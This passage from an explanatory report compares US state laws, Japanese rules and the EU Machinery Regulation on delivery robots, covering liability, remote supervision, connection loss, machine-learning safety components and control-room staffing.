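The robot must also be able to stop in "a reasonably safe time and distance", but the chapter gives no figure for either. With the 0.2-second reaction time used earlier, a robot at 20 mph stops in about 10 metres if it brakes at 0.5 g and in about 22 metres at 2 m/s². A court would have to decide whether 22 metres is reasonably safe.

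Iowa's robots must yield to pedestrians and may not obstruct them, so a robot waiting on a kerb ramp, as Starship's did in Pittsburgh in 2019, would probably break Iowa law. Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 instead classifies the robots as pedestrians and gives them the same rights, according to the Pittsburgh transport association OTMA, although the state also runs an authorisation process. Virginia treats them similarly, according to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*. Pedestrian status helps to settle who goes first when a robot meets a car at a crossing, but not when it meets a wheelchair user.

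Iowa law lets cities close particular roads and pavements where robots would be a safety hazard, but it doesn't let them add licences, fees or limits on operating hours, so a city there could hardly set up a pilot like Chicago's.

### Who pays when a robot hurts somebody?

In Iowa and Arizona, the company counts as the operator when its robot breaks a traffic rule, unless an employee controls the robot outside the scope of the job. The Serve operator who drove the robot past the police tape in Hollywood was still doing the job, though badly, so under laws like these the company would have been responsible. But both states make the company the operator "solely" for judging compliance, so these provisions don't settle who pays damages.

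Iowa applies the law on pedestrians to delivery robots. Someone hurt by a careless pedestrian usually has to prove the carelessness. This works reasonably well if an operator steers a robot into somebody. Carelessness is much harder to prove if a trained detector missed the person, because the victim may have to show what a careful company would have done differently in training or testing, and the company holds most of the evidence.

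The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A victim has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

American states also require liability insurance, with minimum cover of $500,000 in Iowa, $250,000 in Georgia and $100,000 in Florida and Virginia. Florida's minimum covers all of a company's robots combined. If nine people were hurt, as may have happened on the bus in Tallinn, that minimum would provide about $11,000 each. The company would still owe any damages above that, but a small company might not have the money. Serve Robotics warns its investors that incidents involving human supervision, connectivity or automation could lead to product liability claims that its insurance doesn't cover.

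### Japan puts the operator in the definition

Japan's Road Traffic Act has had a category for remotely operated small vehicles since 1 April 2023. A delivery robot that meets the size and structure requirements may use the same paths as pedestrians at up to 6 km/h while a human controls it remotely, according to METI, the Japanese economy ministry. The company must file a notification first (METI, 2023).

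"Controls" must have a loose meaning here, because TransportXtra's *Automated local delivery robots to begin legal service in Japan* (2023) describes people monitoring groups of robots, and nobody can steer a whole group at once. A robot that does nearly all of its own driving can therefore still legally be a remotely operated vehicle. If a company's software became good enough to run without a human operator, its robots would no longer fit the category.

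The speed limit is less open to interpretation. Starship's robots already travel at about 6 km/h, but Coco's would have to slow down from their usual limit of 8 km/h.

### Stop, start or move to safety

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will set out in much more detail what a remote operator may do. It doesn't name delivery robots, but it covers most powered machines with moving parts, except motor vehicles that come under separate EU laws. A pavement robot therefore probably counts as machinery, though it's less certain whether a fast robot built partly for the road does. National traffic law still determines where either may drive.

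The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can perform all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts and give limited orders. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, so Starship could continue to run several thousand robots without somebody watching each one.

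The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. They may tell a robot at the kerb to go, because that is a start order. They may draw a path around a skip only if the far side counts as a safe position, and they may not steer the robot to a customer's door with a joystick. A company that wanted an operator to steer this way would presumably have to treat them as a "driver", which the regulation defines to include people who guide a machine by remote control.

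The control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor orders a movement. Serve's emergency brake works the same way.

The supervisor may order a movement only while the protective devices are working, which makes it harder to help the robot that has stopped halfway across a road because of a wet leaf on its sensor. A separate provision allows a machine to run with a protective device disabled, in a special mode with reduced risk, if the operator has to keep holding the control. That resembles an override at crawling speed. But the provision seems to have been written for people standing next to a machine, so a company couldn't be sure that it covers somebody at a screen.

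The supervisor must also get "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and surroundings, and an alert about any unforeseen or dangerous situation that needs intervention. No detector described earlier comes close to catching every such situation. CUSP missed 40% of hazards, and the robot in Tallinn couldn't have reported a red light that it had mistaken for green. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires the manufacturer to get as close to it as possible. After an accident, there would be much room to dispute whether the manufacturer had done so.

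### If the link drops on a crossing

For remote driving, the European Union requires a machine to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, or if the machine receives a stop signal, detects a fault in a safety-related part, or receives no validation signal within a specified time. The last condition describes the timer that engineers already use to detect a lost connection. The manufacturer chooses the time limit.

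Two requirements are hard to reconcile for a robot driving itself. A lost connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, which suggests that a robot halfway across a road should continue to the kerb. But the machine must not be able to operate while its supervisory function is inactive. If a dropped link makes that function inactive, the second requirement, read literally, would make the robot stop in front of traffic.

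The sensible interpretation is that the robot is allowed to finish crossing before it shuts down. The European Commission is preparing a guide that could confirm this. As of May 2026, it had released only draft chapters, according to IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machine safety.

In the United States, Georgia requires that someone be able to take control whenever the robot is operating, so a company may break the law as soon as the signal fails, whatever the robot does next. Neither Georgia's rule nor Iowa's specifies whether the robot should then stop or keep going.

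### Is a trained network "self-evolving"?

The Machinery Regulation also treats some learned software more strictly than written code. This depends on whether the software performs a safety function, meaning one that protects people from a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Emergency braking is clearly a safety function, but a network that only picks the quickest route to a restaurant probably doesn't perform one.

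Part A of the regulation's first annex lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. Everything in Part A must undergo an outside assessment, according to the European Parliament. The assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this purpose.

Part B is less strict. It includes devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, manufacturers can assess Part B products without a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU accepts as a way of meeting its rules.

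But most networks on delivery robots don't change while the robot drives, because engineers freeze the weights after training, before installing them. Intertek (2025) argues that frozen networks will probably count as self-evolving anyway, because the behaviour they show in use evolved during training. Intertek sells testing and certification, so a broad reading of the term would be good for its business.

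Some of the wording supports a narrower reading. A manufacturer has to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifecycle, which sounds like software that keeps changing after the sale. But the purpose of Part A supports the broader reading, because one reason for listing a product there is uncertainty about how to assess its risks, and that also applies to a frozen network that can't tell wet cement from pavement. Since the law could be read either way, a cautious company will plan for a notified body.

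| Part of a robot | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Brake built in-house, with a written distance limit | The manufacturer assesses it |
| Separately sold person detector with written logic | Part B |
| Frozen network that makes the robot stop for people | Disputed, Part A on Intertek's reading |
| Network that triggers the brake and keeps learning in service | Part A |
| Network that only chooses a route | Neither part, if it has no safety function |

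This gives companies another reason to put the emergency brake in simple written code with its own sensors. But the trained detector that looks for cars before the robot crosses a road probably performs a safety function too, so a separate brake doesn't exempt all the rest of the software.

When a learned system is built into a machine, Part A covers only that system. A notified body could therefore approve a better detector without examining the dozens of other components whose thresholds no longer suit the new detector's scores. The manufacturer remains responsible for the whole robot. A company that retrains its detector every month may also have to return to the notified body each time, since changes that affect safety normally need further approval.

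The European Union also forbids changing a machine's settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even when the machine makes the changes itself while learning. This restricts networks that keep learning on the street.

### What changed in July 2026

Regulation 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended both the EU's Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later.

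The final text, from the Council of the European Union (2026), moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation, so a machine with a learned safety function will not come under two sets of technical rules. The Commission must set out these requirements in a supplementary law, called a delegated act, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

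The AI Act's article on human oversight is unusually relevant to remote operators because it mentions automation bias. If the Commission carries this provision over, a manufacturer may have to show how its screen helps an operator reject a bad plan.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the period until then a "two-year limbo". It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to detect a worker and leaves no record of why. The concern is reasonable, but moving the rules did not alone cause the delay. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028, so those rules would not have protected the worker any sooner.

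From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require a machine with self-evolving behaviour to store data for a year on the decisions of its safety software. The data are only for showing an authority that the machine meets the rules, and the regulation gives the injured worker no right to see them.

EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, notes in its article *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that harmonised AI standards under the Machinery Regulation aren't available yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

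### Standards for stopping, and for software that learns

Older safety standards deal with stopping in detail. IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories of stop. In category 0, the machine cuts power to its motors at once. In category 1, it brakes under power and then cuts the power, and in category 2 it keeps the power on after it has stopped. A robot whose spring brake clamps when the battery fails makes a category 0 stop. That is fine on a pavement, but a robot crossing a road needs power to reach the kerb. IEC 60204-1 also requires a wirelessly controlled machine to stop if it loses the control signal in a way that could cause a hazard.

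ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions from level a to level e. Level d, the second highest, covers rates from one dangerous failure in a million hours to one in ten million. Engineers can estimate this rate for a relay or a brake circuit from its parts' failure rates, its backup channels and its self-tests.

A neural network has no such parts to wear out, but it can fail because of what is in front of the camera, so its failure rate depends on the street. By the rule of three, a company would need 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to support even the lower limit of level d from road experience alone. At the 6,676 robot-hours a day that Serve reported for the end of 2025, this would take about 450 days without any change to the software.

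UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers machine learning and requires a safety case. Heinla and Kendall both accept that they have to make one. The standard doesn't set a failure rate that every product must meet.

### Rules for a control room

Rules about operators are of little use if all the operators are busy. The table compares the most complete American statute discussed here with the Machinery Regulation.

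| Question | Iowa | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly must an operator respond? | No limit | No limit |
| How many robots may one operator supervise? | No limit | No limit |
| What must happen if the link drops? | Nothing specific | No hazardous situation may result, and a remotely driven machine must stop |
| Must the company report incidents? | No | Specific duties for high-risk AI are due by August 2028 |

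European Union law comes closest to dealing with the operator's workload in a section on ergonomics. A machine's design must avoid setting the operator's pace of work or requiring monitoring that takes lengthy concentration. A queue of alerts sets the pace almost by definition, so an inspector could use this section against an overloaded control room. But the section covers the operator's fatigue and stress, not response times, and a comfortable operator may still leave a robot waiting for ten minutes.

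Crash reporting is weak in the United States partly because of how the law classifies delivery robots. The road-safety regulator NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars. But a personal delivery device is by definition not a motor vehicle, according to the *Automated Delivery Vehicles and Devices Whitepaper* by AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle administrators. Companies therefore probably don't have to report to NHTSA when a robot knocks somebody over on a pavement. Iowa does require each robot to carry an identification number and the company's contact details, so a victim can contact the company.

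A legal limit on robots per operator would be easy to check but would suit few fleets, because the right number depends on how often the robots call for help. A city could instead set a response time, such as requiring companies to answer 95% of calls within a minute. The imaginary control room with 210 robots would narrowly miss that target with 12 operators, because 6% of calls would wait longer, and would easily meet it with 13. The required response time should be much shorter for a robot standing in a road than for one on a wide pavement.
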